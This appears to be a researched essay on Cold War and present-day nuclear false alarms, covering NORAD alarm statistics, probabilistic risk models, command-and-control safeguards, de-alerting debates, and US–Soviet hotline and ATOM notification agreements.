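The State Department took the volume containing Perroots's memo off its website in 2022 and put it back in January 2025 without the 15 pages that contained the memo, the CIA's reply and long quotations from the board's report. Jones's *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History* revealed the deletion in the *Washington Post* in November 2025. A comparison of the other volumes in the series with their archived copies found no similar deletion.

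A State Department spokesperson told Jones that the department had removed the pages because of his own lawsuit against the CIA for a copy of the original memo. The courts ruled that the CIA did not have to release it, partly because the agency "was not properly involved" in the earlier publication. But according to the National Security Archive, the appeals court did not say that the State Department should withdraw what it had already printed. The department said it did not have to tell the public about the removal.

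The National Security Archive has put copies of the deleted pages online, so the evidence is still available. But historians still cannot compare the printed memo with the original or read the passages that the government had already cut. In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all nine members of the committee of historians that oversees the series. The dismissals came after the altered volume had appeared, so they do not explain the deletion.

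### How frightened was Moscow?

Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland almost certainly took steps that American intelligence had previously seen only in crises. Some KGB officers and military commanders probably also thought an exercise could hide an attack, because their instructions included that warning. But there is no good evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack that November or considered striking first, and the Politburo's records and the date the alert ended suggest that they did neither. The relevant KGB and General Staff files might change these conclusions, but most remain closed.

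RYAN probably produced false reports, but nobody has shown that one of them caused Soviet forces to move. In a later study, which the National Security Archive published in 2025, the CIA said it did not know how far the war scare reflected "a real fear of imminent nuclear war" and how far Soviet officials had used it for their own ends.

The more plausible danger was lower in the chain of command, between air forces that were watching each other. Soviet commanders armed aircraft during a NATO exercise, and Minter considered arming his in return. If he had, Soviet officers would have had to interpret a real American alert, perhaps within hours, while under instructions to look for signs of attack. Nobody knows whether they would have concluded that an attack was coming.

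## How likely was a false alarm to end in war?

Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences on possible threats to North America in 1979 and the first half of 1980. In the same period, they counted only four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conference, the call that would have brought in the president.

Officers therefore had to consider a possible attack every three or four days. There was only one call of a more serious kind for every 37 of these conferences, which suggests that the officers were good at rejecting false reports.

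Barbara Marsh, a Navy lieutenant, obtained a longer series from NORAD for her master's thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985).

| Year | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 255 | 0 |

The middle column adds up to 999 possible threats in seven years, none of which was an attack. The count rises steeply, but Marsh attributes the increase to NORAD having more sensitive sensors to test and calibrate, the Soviet Union testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff changing the criteria for convening a conference.

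The last column is less reliable. NORAD reported two threat assessment conferences for 1978, but Odom had told Brzezinski about a third by June of that year. The zeros after 1980 partly reflect a new procedure. If the sensor site did not confirm what NORAD's screens showed, the commander would probably look for a fault before calling in more senior people. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures.

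### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the rarity of real attacks matters. Let a be the chance of a real attack in some period and f the average number of false alarms in the same period. If every real attack sets off an alarm, and both a and f are small, the chance that a particular alarm is real is about a ÷ (a + f).

There were four mistaken threat assessment conferences in 18 months, or about 2.7 a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a Soviet attack in an ordinary year was one in 1,000. Then about one such conference in 2,700 would have been called because of a real attack, and officers who assumed that the equipment was wrong would almost always have been right.

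If relations had collapsed and the chance of an attack this week were 10 per cent, an alarm that looked exactly the same on the screens would signal a real attack about two times in three, because an average week contains only about 0.05 false conferences.

The 10 per cent has to come from intelligence reports and human judgement, which may be wrong. A government that had frightened itself with a programme like RYAN would find a false missile warning much more convincing. A crisis would probably also produce more false alarms, because both sides would be moving their forces. If false alarms became five times as common, the chance that a given warning was real would fall to about three in ten.

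A more reliable warning system would produce fewer false alarms, but it would also give leaders more reason to believe each one. If false alarms came at the average rate for the whole of 1977–83, less than one threat assessment conference a year, an alarm in that bad week would be real nearly nine times in ten.

One good check could still show that an alarm was probably false. Suppose that satellites and radars are a hundred times more likely to detect nothing during a computer fault than during a real attack. An officer who starts with odds of two to one in favour of an attack, then learns that the sensors have detected nothing, should lower the chance to about one in 50. Officers made this check within minutes in November 1979 and June 1980. It could have worked in a crisis too, provided they had the time and trusted the sensors.

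### Two sensors wrong at the same time

Dual phenomenology protects against a single faulty sensor, since satellites and radars would have to produce matching false signals at almost the same moment. Suppose that each type of sensor produces 40 false signals a year, roughly half the 1979 total, and that each signal lasts ten minutes. A satellite signal and a radar signal overlap if they begin within ten minutes of each other, which gives a window of 20 minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the expected number of overlaps is 40 × 40 × 20 ÷ 525,600, or about 0.06 a year, which is about one every 16 years.

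The number of overlaps grows with the square of the number of signals. At the 1983 rate, one would occur about every 19 months. But most would not look like confirmation, which would also require the two sensors to report similar missiles coming from the same place.

Marsh estimated a much lower risk. She assumed that all the sensors together would produce one serious false alarm a year, and calculated how often a second would begin within 27 minutes of the first. The two would then overlap for at least three minutes of an ICBM's half-hour flight, long enough to launch American missiles. By her estimate, this would happen once in 19,467 years, or once in 58,400 years for the shorter flight of a submarine missile.

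The estimates of 16 years and 19,467 years differ mainly because they count different events as false alarms. The first calculation includes every signal that led to a conference, while Marsh included only the few that reached a threat assessment conference. Her figure also depends on the president waiting for the second sensor. She estimated that a president willing to fire on a report from one sensor could face that choice about once a year.

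There might not have been time to wait for confirmation, though. In Marsh's timeline for a submarine attack, the second sensor might take nine and a half minutes to detect the missile, but a launch order had to be given within nine minutes to be useful. A president who insisted on confirmation could have lost the chance to launch before the first warhead landed.

Both calculations also assume that the two types of sensor fail independently, but a fault in NORAD's shared computers could produce false reports from both. NORAD's spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computer or communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year, although NORAD had kept no record of these incidents before June 1980. If one in 50 of them produced matching satellite and radar reports, that would happen about once in 20 years, or roughly a thousand times as often as Marsh's coincidence.

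A crisis could also weaken the protection in another way. Blair, quoted in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), says NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so a false alarm from the satellites or the radars alone could be enough to produce high confidence.

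NORAD also worried that an unexplained sensor failure might be sabotage. During a nuclear crisis, it would have treated such a failure as evidence of an attack, even though the same failure was harmless in normal times. At the 1983 rate, a month-long crisis would also have produced about 21 possible threats without any enemy action.

Bayes' rule requires taking intelligence into account. But the intelligence might consist of reports of Soviet precautions against an American alert, which might itself have been a response to earlier Soviet precautions. Neither set of precautions would be independent evidence that the other side meant to attack.

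### Putting a number on the whole chain

Engineers estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened by listing the steps that could lead to it and finding the probability of each. Hellman explains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that this method is well established in nuclear power and spaceflight but difficult to apply to nuclear deterrence. Nobody can run repeated tests to measure how often a president would fire on a false alarm, as engineers can to measure how often a valve fails.

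An early model by Bernard Bereanu avoided this difficulty by leaving people out. It treated the American and Soviet warning and launch systems as one machine, in which a false alarm on one side would automatically set off the other. Marsh objected that the computers that processed warnings did not control the missiles, and that people had to decide at every step.

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) considered how a false alarm might last longer than the time available to investigate it. They used NORAD's figures and assumed that both countries would adopt launch on warning in a serious crisis. They concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises.

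Whether officers resolve a false alarm in time depends heavily on how long leaders have to decide. A later model, whose timings come from this work, assumes that officers need an average of about three and a half minutes to resolve an alarm, and that the chance of an alarm lasting longer than w minutes is e^(−w/3.5). On these assumptions, about three alarms in 1,000 remain unresolved after 20 minutes, but four in ten remain unresolved after three and a quarter minutes, which is a middle estimate of the time an American president would have in a submarine attack.

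The 50 per cent figure is the chance that a dangerous false alarm will occur if there is already a long crisis and both sides have adopted launch on warning. It is not the chance of war. Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often such a crisis would arise. Marsh had also criticised an earlier model by two of them, Sennott and Crissey, for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. That model assumed retaliation would be automatic if time ran out, although in practice a president could still wait.

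Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, tried to cover the whole path from a false alarm to a launch by the United States or Russia. Their computer model drew 10,000 random combinations of values for the uncertain steps. These were the most important inputs.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crisis in a given year | 0 to 6 per cent, most likely 2 | The Cuban missile crisis as the only clear case in 50 years |
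| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Conferences on possible threats | 43 to 255 a year | NORAD, 1977–83 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 0 or 2 a year | NORAD, 1977–83 |
| Chance that leaders fire on a very serious false alarm in calm times | One in three on average | One Russian case, in 1995 |
| The same chance in a crisis | One in two on average | No cases |

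In the model, the median chance of inadvertent war was 0.9 per cent a year and the mean was 2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent. Assuming that leaders would never launch in response to a false alarm in calm times lowered the median to 0.3 per cent, with a range of 0.001 to 5 per cent.

The weakest inputs are the last two. In 1995 Russian radars picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket whose height and speed resembled those of an American Trident missile. Forden and colleagues report that Boris Yeltsin was directly involved in assessing the alarm and deciding not to retaliate, though the Russian government never released the official details. Barrett and colleagues began by treating every launch probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then updated on this one decision not to launch. This gave an average chance of one in three that the next leader would launch.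 Ten cases without a launch would have reduced it to one in twelve. The one-in-three figure mostly reflects a lack of evidence and is a poor guide to how leaders behave.

When the researchers assumed fewer false alarms, the estimated risk did not fall in proportion. Fewer past alarms meant less evidence that officers would stop the next one, so the same method gave each remaining alarm a higher chance of reaching the leaders.

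The researchers also assumed that Soviet and Russian warning systems worked much like American ones, and that alarm rates from around 1980 still applied in 2013. They used the older rates because NORAD had released no figures since the mid-1980s. They thought their estimate of the chance of a crisis was probably too high, but the model also left out many ways a war could start, so its total could be too low.

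The comparisons are more useful than the totals. About half the risk came from crises, although the inputs imply that the two countries would spend an average of only about 14 hours a year in crisis. The median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent if both sides kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts and each believed the other had done so. These comparisons depend on the same assumptions as the totals, but they show why decision time matters so much.

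Decades without a nuclear war do little to narrow the range of estimates. Barrett and colleagues calculated that the 37 years without one from 1975 to 2012 were statistical grounds to reject only an annual risk above about 8 per cent. If the risk were 2 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding war throughout that period would still be 47 per cent. If it were one in 10,000, avoiding war would be almost certain. The record therefore somewhat favours the low estimate, but it can't rule out the high one.

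Other estimates are also around 1 per cent a year. Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2013) put the chance of nuclear war over the previous 66 years at more than 50 per cent, or slightly over 1 per cent a year. Hellman had earlier suggested about 1 per cent a year. But both included routes to war other than false alarms, and Barrett and colleagues used Hellman's estimate of how often crises occur, so the agreement is weaker support than three independent estimates would be.

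### Were these accidents bound to happen?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways nobody expects. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device can interact with the rest of the system in a new way.

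The alarms of June 1980 fit this theory well. The faulty chip put false missile numbers into routine messages that NORAD sent to check that its lines were working, so a safety measure helped cause the first alarm. Three days later, NORAD caused a second alarm while trying to find the fault.

The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the alarms might have had worse consequences if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Nervous officials might have launched the bombers or done something more dangerous. Sagan also thought the Pentagon learned too little because it blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual rather than the design of the command system.

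Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, had a similar worry in 1979. He wrote that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he was disturbed by the "complacency about handling them".

Critics of normal accident theory answer that some organisations run dangerous technology for decades with very few serious accidents. They credit backup systems, constant training and a habit of learning from small failures. NORAD learned something from the 1980 false alarms, since it changed the format of its test messages and stopped testing software on the live system. Perrow's theory also doesn't predict when an accident will happen, so a system that is bound to fail eventually might do so next year or in a thousand years.

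A more specific objection is that the warning system was tightly coupled internally but much more loosely connected to launch. A bad chip could put false missiles on a screen hundreds of miles away in seconds. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who judged whether an attack was under way separate from those who would respond to it. The theory gives good reason to expect more false alarms, but whether an alarm led to war depended on people who could refuse to act on it.

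Blair thought this separation had weakened. In his view, adding launch under attack to the war plan undermined older safeguards, such as waiting to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. Blair knew the system from the inside, but outsiders can't check some of his evidence. The Pentagon classified one of his studies so highly that the National Security Archive has been unable to find it.

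### Luck and safeguards

The senators concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to nuclear war in June 1980. Equipment had produced false information, but people had judged it correctly and prevented any irrevocable action. The bomber crews had started their engines, but an attack would have required many further decisions.

Harold Brown gave Carter the same assurance. He warned that another malfunction might someday cause another false alert, but argued that "human safeguards" left "no chance" of an irretrievable action. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais later reviewed the best-known nuclear close calls and concluded that prudent leaders and effective controls were enough to explain why none had ended in nuclear war.

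An opinion piece in Warrior Maven calls claims of a near miss "greatly exaggerated" because no missile attack conference has ever taken place. That is a fair argument against the claim that an American president nearly ordered a launch in 1979 or 1980. It is weaker evidence about what a president would have done, since none ever had to decide whether to launch.

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas believes that accounts like these give too much credit to control and too little to luck, by which he means that a good outcome depended on something nobody had planned or could control. Petrov's presence at Serpukhov-15 in September 1983 is an example. Chatham House notes that he was filling in that night for a sick colleague. Blair, who had met Petrov, thought he was less conditioned than other officers to accept a computer's assessment as final.

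Yet the officer Petrov replaced might also have rejected the alarm, and commanders above either man could still have checked the radars. Luck influenced who judged the alarm first, but nobody knows whether that changed the outcome.

### What a near miss can prove

A near miss shows that a fault could get as far as it did, but it is much weaker evidence about the steps that remained. The 999 conferences on possible threats are good evidence that officers in normal times could reject a doubtful report. None of the six threat assessment conferences in NORAD's figures led to a missile attack conference, but six is a tiny sample. Even if each had carried a 39 per cent chance of doing so, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance that none did. There are no American cases from which to judge the final decision to fire.

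The reasons each alarm stopped are more informative. In November 1979, officers checked the sensor data directly, as the system's designers had intended, so that success counts in favour of the safeguards. The error itself also helped officers in June 1980, when it happened to be random, and in September 1983, when it happened to be small. A more consistent or larger error might have been harder to dismiss.

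None of these alarms happened during a crisis as severe as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. False warnings did occur during that crisis, some involving NORAD, though they remained almost unknown for many years. They did not lead to war, which is some evidence that people can reject an alarm even when they expect an attack. But they came before NORAD linked its warning computers and before launch under attack entered the war plan.

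A single false alarm in normal times was probably very unlikely to end in war. Officers had several chances to find the mistake, and leaders had little reason to think an attack was coming. The senators' verdict on June 1980 is sound if it applies only to those two days. Brown went too far in saying there was "no chance", because he could not know how he or Carter would have reacted to the same screens during a crisis.

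Brown also left out the Soviet side. Reporters asked Pentagon officials whether, if a false alarm put American forces on alert, Soviet duty officers might see this and respond with an alert of their own. One official would not rule out such a chain reaction and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

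## Did planners neglect error, and what did their reforms leave in place?

American planners of nuclear command and control worried about mistakes from the 1950s onwards, before the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and built several safeguards against them. Most of these guarded against weapons going off or people acting without a valid order. Planners did much less about false information reaching leaders who had the authority to act on it.

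### What planners did to prevent mistakes

The first important safeguard came from the same RAND research on bomber bases that had drawn attention to surprise attack. A bomber that waited on the ground until a warning was certain might never take off. In 1956 Wohlstetter and his colleagues Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen proposed that bombers take off on a doubtful warning, fly towards the Soviet Union and turn back at a set point unless they received a further order to attack. SAC adopted the procedure, which it called "fail-safe" and later "positive control".

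A crew's response to radio silence mattered because a broken radio could have started a war if bombers had flown on unless recalled. Under fail-safe, a crew with a broken radio went home, but an enemy could also send the crew home by jamming the radio.

The Soviet Union saw the precaution as a threat. A Soviet radar operator who saw the bombers coming could not know that their crews meant to turn round. After American press reports about fail-safe flights in April 1958, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, protested that American bombers were flying towards his country with hydrogen bombs, and the Soviet Union took its complaint to the UN Security Council.

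Planners also fitted weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that keep a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right numbers. By 1960 the United States had many weapons at allied bases in Europe, and visiting congressmen found some on allied aircraft guarded by a single American sentry. In 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. Missile crews worked under a two-person rule. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers had to turn their keys together, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both.

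These measures show that planners took some kinds of error seriously. But locks and paired officers do not protect against a valid presidential order based on a false report. Only the bombers' turn-back point and the requirement for warnings from two kinds of sensor dealt with false warnings. Missiles could not turn back, and a submarine attack might leave no time to wait for the second sensor.

Engineers could have fitted missiles with devices to destroy them after launch. In 1992 a Pentagon advisory committee led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, examined this idea. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), a study group identified five versions, but little is public about what the committee recommended or whether the Pentagon acted on it. One objection is that an enemy who learned the destruct signal could use it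 to stop a real retaliation.

### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always fire when the president orders it and must never fire otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem in his book *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, a later collection, notes that policymakers recognised the problem early in the nuclear age. The Kirkpatrick committee worked from the same two requirements, which the Pentagon called "assure/assure-against".

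The two requirements conflict because anything that can stop a wrongful launch can also stop a rightful one. Suppose, for illustration, that an order must pass five safeguards and each lets through 98 of every 100 valid orders. Only about 90 in 100 would pass all five. Each safeguard also takes some of the few minutes in which a launch order would still be useful.

The military can measure the "always" side. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, the command now in charge of American nuclear forces has the services test how reliably crews would receive a valid order and carry out every step needed to fire. Nobody can run a similar test of how often a president would act on a false alarm. An officer who proposes a new safeguard may therefore have to defend a measurable loss of reliability without being able to show how much the safeguard would reduce that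 risk.

This helps explain why the commands resisted locks. Blair, the former Minuteman officer, wrote in 2004 that SAC had kept the Minuteman locks set to eight zeros until 1977 because it feared codes would delay a launch. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used a code of eight zeros to launch or unlock a Minuteman. If Blair was right, SAC installed the locks as ordered but gave up most of their protection.

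The Navy had a better reason to object. A submarine might have to retaliate after an attack had destroyed the headquarters that would send the unlocking code, and a lock could then leave it unable to fire its missiles. NTI found that American missile submarines did not all have coded locks until 1996 or 1997. That was about 35 years after Kennedy's order and several years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

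Eisenhower's advance instructions to commanders had favoured "always" as well, since they allowed retaliation even if the president was dead. Giles David Arceneaux, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, argues that states endanger stability when they give lower-level commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis. But leaders who fear an attack on their headquarters have the strongest reason to delegate early.

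### The errors nobody counted

NORAD counted the doubtful signals its sensors picked up, but it kept no record of its own equipment failures before June 1980. As a result, nobody could tell whether these failures were becoming more common or whether several had the same cause.

NORAD was still testing software on its live computers in 1979, although test data had caused a false alarm during the Cuban missile crisis. Sagan describes the case in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). On 28 October 1962, as the crisis was ending, a radar station in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit near Tampa, Florida. Its operators had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon, and they confused the two. NORAD learned the report was false when no explosion followed.

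Even investigators of the false alarms kept returning to the possibility of a real attack. Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers could have "dealt with a real attack if it were preceded by stray and erroneous data". The question was fair, because an enemy might plant false data to confuse the officers or teach them to ignore their screens. But the senators did not ask what the officers would have done with the same false data in the middle of a crisis.

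Hart and Goldwater did see a more general problem with the officers' instructions. Officers under the pressure of an attack would need a checklist prepared in advance, but the senators doubted that anyone could write one for every situation. They also wondered whether the officers had enough training to know when to rely on their own judgement instead.

Sagan thought organisations learn slowly from near misses even when their staff are competent. The cause of a failure is often unclear, so those involved can each favour the explanation that suits them. People who report their own mistakes may harm their careers, and secrecy stops outsiders from checking for omissions. A false alarm that ends harmlessly can look like proof that the safeguards work. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan concluded that defence officials had persuaded themselves the system was "foolproof".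 This conclusion fits Brown's assurance to Carter about "human safeguards", although Brown expected more false alarms.

NORAD learned some lessons from its false alarms. It sent up fighters in November 1979 but kept them on the ground in June 1980, and the repairs of 1980–81 addressed the faults behind both alarms. The wider problems took much longer to fix. In testimony summarised in GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), the auditors told Congress that NORAD had addressed the causes of the false events but that "the false events have not stopped".

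Some false events were unavoidable in a system designed to be sensitive, but other problems were harder to excuse. Computers at NORAD and the other commands still did not process data identically, so two command posts comparing screens might disagree even when nothing was broken. Software was difficult to change because the designers had not separated the system's functions, and modern computers would not be ready before 1992. Congress had recommended quarterly reports on the modernisation, which would have cost little and shown whether the repairs were working, but GAO found no evidence that anyone was submitting them.

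### Would slower missiles be safer?

The repairs made false alarms less likely and easier to recognise, but they did not change how quickly the missiles could be launched. Some critics wanted to slow launches by de-alerting, which means altering missiles so that nobody can launch them for hours or days. Blair and two Princeton researchers, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel, argued for this in *Scientific American* in 1997. A government could, for instance, store the warheads away from the missiles, or disable the launch circuit in each silo so that a technician would have to go there to reconnect it.

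In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the United States' bombers off alert, along with 450 Minuteman II missiles that were due for retirement. Strategic Air Command's bomber crews no longer waited near armed aircraft, so a false alarm like those of June 1980 would not have sent them to start their engines. The newer Minuteman III missiles remained ready to fire.

The case for going further, by de-alerting missiles, is that if a false alarm usually lasts minutes and the missiles need a day to prepare, officers will almost certainly find the mistake before the missiles can be launched. It would also be the kind of observable step that Schelling had looked for, since inspectors can see whether a warhead is in a storehouse.

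The main objection to taking missiles off alert is that governments would want them back on alert in a crisis. Suppose each side needed 24 hours, and one began six hours before the other. For six hours only its missiles would be ready, so both sides would have a reason to start early. Each might also see the other's warheads moving towards the silos, the sort of evidence Operation RYAN told Soviet officers to look for. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) briefly makes this argument, warning that lower alert levels could give an adversary more incentive to attack, or to apply pressure by raising its own readiness.

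The danger of this race depends on what the winner could do with six hours. The winner could destroy a deterrent kept entirely in silos, but the United States also has missile submarines at sea, which could retaliate even if the silos were destroyed. The Department of Defense wrote in the same review that American forces can withstand an initial attack and do not rely on launching while under attack. If that is true, the United States would lose little by making its silo missiles slower to launch. The objection is stronger for Russia, which keeps a larger share of its warheads on land, and for any country that doubts its orders would reach its submarines after an attack.

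De-alerting would therefore make a mistaken launch much less likely in normal times, before anyone had started putting missiles back on alert, but its effect in a long crisis is less clear. Once the missiles were back on alert, the old danger would return, and each government would have just watched the other prepare for war. The record of past false alarms isn't enough to settle the question. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, accepts that false alarms have occurred and that American and Russian forces can launch before an attack lands, but it finds past incidents hard to interpret.

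Another approach is to leave the missiles on alert and give the president a reason not to hurry. Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral and former vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed a delayed response option to relieve the time pressure of launching under attack. Because the missiles would stay on alert, neither side would have to race to put them back on alert. But a delayed response works only if the order and enough of the forces survive the attack, and American planners had doubted since the 1950s that they would. Other governments would also have to take the new policy on trust, since the missiles would look the same from outside.

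### Launch on warning in 2026

The United States still has the option to launch under attack. The 2022 review describes American ICBMs as on "day-to-day alert" under several layers of control, and denies that they are on "hair trigger" alert. Each missile normally carries one warhead, which makes it a less attractive target, and is aimed day to day at open ocean. A human must take part in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

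The Department of Defense also expected a president to have time for full deliberation "in the most plausible scenarios". This is less reassuring about false alarms than about real attacks, because a faulty computer can show an attack that no planner considers plausible.

Congress ordered a new study of such dangers in the defence act for 2022. According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, the study was meant to find better safeguards against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use, including use after a false warning. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, credited the Kirkpatrick committee with more than 50 such steps in 1992, but noted that the technology had changed enormously since then. He expected the next president to be responsible for carrying out the new recommendations. According to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, the reviewers finished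 in 2024 and briefed Congress. Officials have not announced that the review led them to give up launch under attack.

The Trump administration is revising the guidance for using nuclear weapons to emphasize limited strikes more. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that the Pentagon may also put less emphasis on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces. That second change could make a Russian or Chinese leader less afraid of losing missiles in a first strike, and so less inclined to fire on a warning. But the Arms Control Association asks whether the United States would depend more on threats to start a nuclear war.

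Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told a conference in August that he feared a regional war more than a surprise mass attack on the United States. According to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026), he worried that one side might misread a military move as preparation for an all-out attack and have very little time to decide. Wohlstetter's generation built the warning system mainly around a surprise attack. Colby's concern is closer to what Perroots and Minter faced in November 1983, when they had to decide what a Soviet alert meant.

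The Pentagon is replacing much of its command and control equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The new equipment should remove some old weaknesses, but the changeover needs care, because NORAD was introducing a new computer system when the simulated attack appeared on its screens in November 1979.

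Russia's public policy allows a launch before any warhead has landed. In October 2018 Vladimir Putin said that Russia would fire once its warning system had established that missiles were heading for its territory. The nuclear doctrine he approved in November 2024 permits nuclear use on reliable information that ballistic missiles have been launched against Russia or its allies. It also covers a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. The doctrine does not require nuclear use in these cases, and it does not specify how much evidence the General Staff would demand in practice. Podvig's account of Soviet officers waiting for nuclear explosions may or may not apply to Russian officers today.

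Russian officers may also have less information to check a warning against. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. Losing one radar does not disable the whole network, but it can remove the second sensor that would expose a false satellite report.

China is changing the most. It long kept a small force that was not ready for immediate launch, and planned to retaliate after an attack. The Pentagon's annual report for 2025 concluded that China had probably made progress towards an "early warning counterstrike". California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* quotes the Pentagon as comparing this to launch on warning. The Pentagon also thinks China has loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel ICBMs, very likely for such a counterstrike, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly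 vulnerable* (2025). Solid-fuel missiles can launch quickly because crews do not have to fuel them first.

Erickson (2025), who reviewed the Pentagon's report, lists its estimates that China can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds and issue an alert in three to four minutes. Chinese leaders would then have about 26 minutes to assess the warning, make a decision and launch their own missiles if the incoming missile had a 30-minute flight. They would have only six to twelve minutes if the missile came from a submarine and arrived in 10 to 15 minutes.

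These are American estimates, and China has published little about how its officers would check a warning. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Its leaders could regard a launch on warning as consistent with that promise because they would believe the enemy had already fired, but if the warning was false, they would unknowingly break it.

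## Did hotlines and notification agreements work when errors occurred?

Between 1963 and 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union made five agreements to help them ask each other whether a doubtful warning reflected a real launch, and report dangerous mistakes before anyone misread them. There is little sign that either government used these agreements during a false alarm.

### What each agreement requires

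The hotline was a response to the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels and some messages took many hours. A proposal for a direct link had failed in 1958 but succeeded within months of the crisis (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). The line opened on 30 August 1963 and carried typed text between two teletype terminals. Each government had to maintain its end and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but neither was required to send messages.

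The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) describes how the hotline worked in Carter's time. Before an officer in the Pentagon could transmit a message, the White House had to confirm that the president had approved it. A message of two or three sentences could then reach Moscow within five minutes. Translating a message from Moscow took about ten minutes. A question and its answer would have taken at least 15 minutes, not counting the time Soviet leaders needed to read the question and decide what to write. That is half the flight time of an ICBM and possibly the whole flight time of a submarine's missile.

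The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement, created the first duties to notify and has no end date. According to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, each side must immediately report any unexplained incident that may have detonated a nuclear weapon, and any unidentified objects on its warning systems, if there is a risk of nuclear war. Each side must also announce in advance any missile test that will fly beyond its territory towards the other country. Each government decides whether its own accident has created a risk of war, so it can usually find a reason not to report the accident.

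In 1976 the two governments agreed on a faster way to send these reports. Each would hold the full text of six messages, so the sender would transmit only the word ATOM and a number. The arrangement took effect in March 1977 and, according to the National Security Archive, apparently stayed secret until 2013.

| Code | Situation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accident or unexplained incident may have detonated a nuclear weapon | To inform |
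| ATOM 222 | Missile warning systems have detected unidentified objects | To ask for an explanation |
| ATOM 333 | Something has interfered with the warning systems or their communications | To ask for an explanation |
| ATOM 444 | A missile without a nuclear warhead has gone off course, and the other side might misread its flight | To inform |
| ATOM 555 | There has been an unexplained nuclear incident, and the sender might misread the other side's actions | To ask for an explanation |
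| ATOM 666 | There has been an unexplained nuclear incident, and the other side might misread the sender's actions | To inform |

The codes let governments ask questions more quickly, but they didn't speed up the replies. A government that received ATOM 222 had to send any relevant information it had, and there was no code for "we have fired nothing".

Sending ATOM 222 could also have been dangerous. Soviet leaders would have known they had launched nothing, and would have learned from the message that American screens were showing missiles. They might then have feared that the United States was about to fire by mistake, which by Schelling's reasoning would have given them a motive to fire first. An American president might sensibly have waited until officers had identified the alarm as false, but by then there would have seemed little need to send the message.

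The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed to set up in September 1987, had a narrower role than first proposed. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, trace the idea to a working group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, which wanted centres where staff would watch for nuclear incidents day and night and discuss each side's forces and doctrine. The final agreement created an office in the State Department and another in the Soviet defence ministry to exchange the notices that other treaties required. CIA reports from the time show that the American delegation had suggested various roles and the Soviet delegation had insisted on a strictly nuclear one, although some American commentators blamed the Reagan administration for shrinking the plan.

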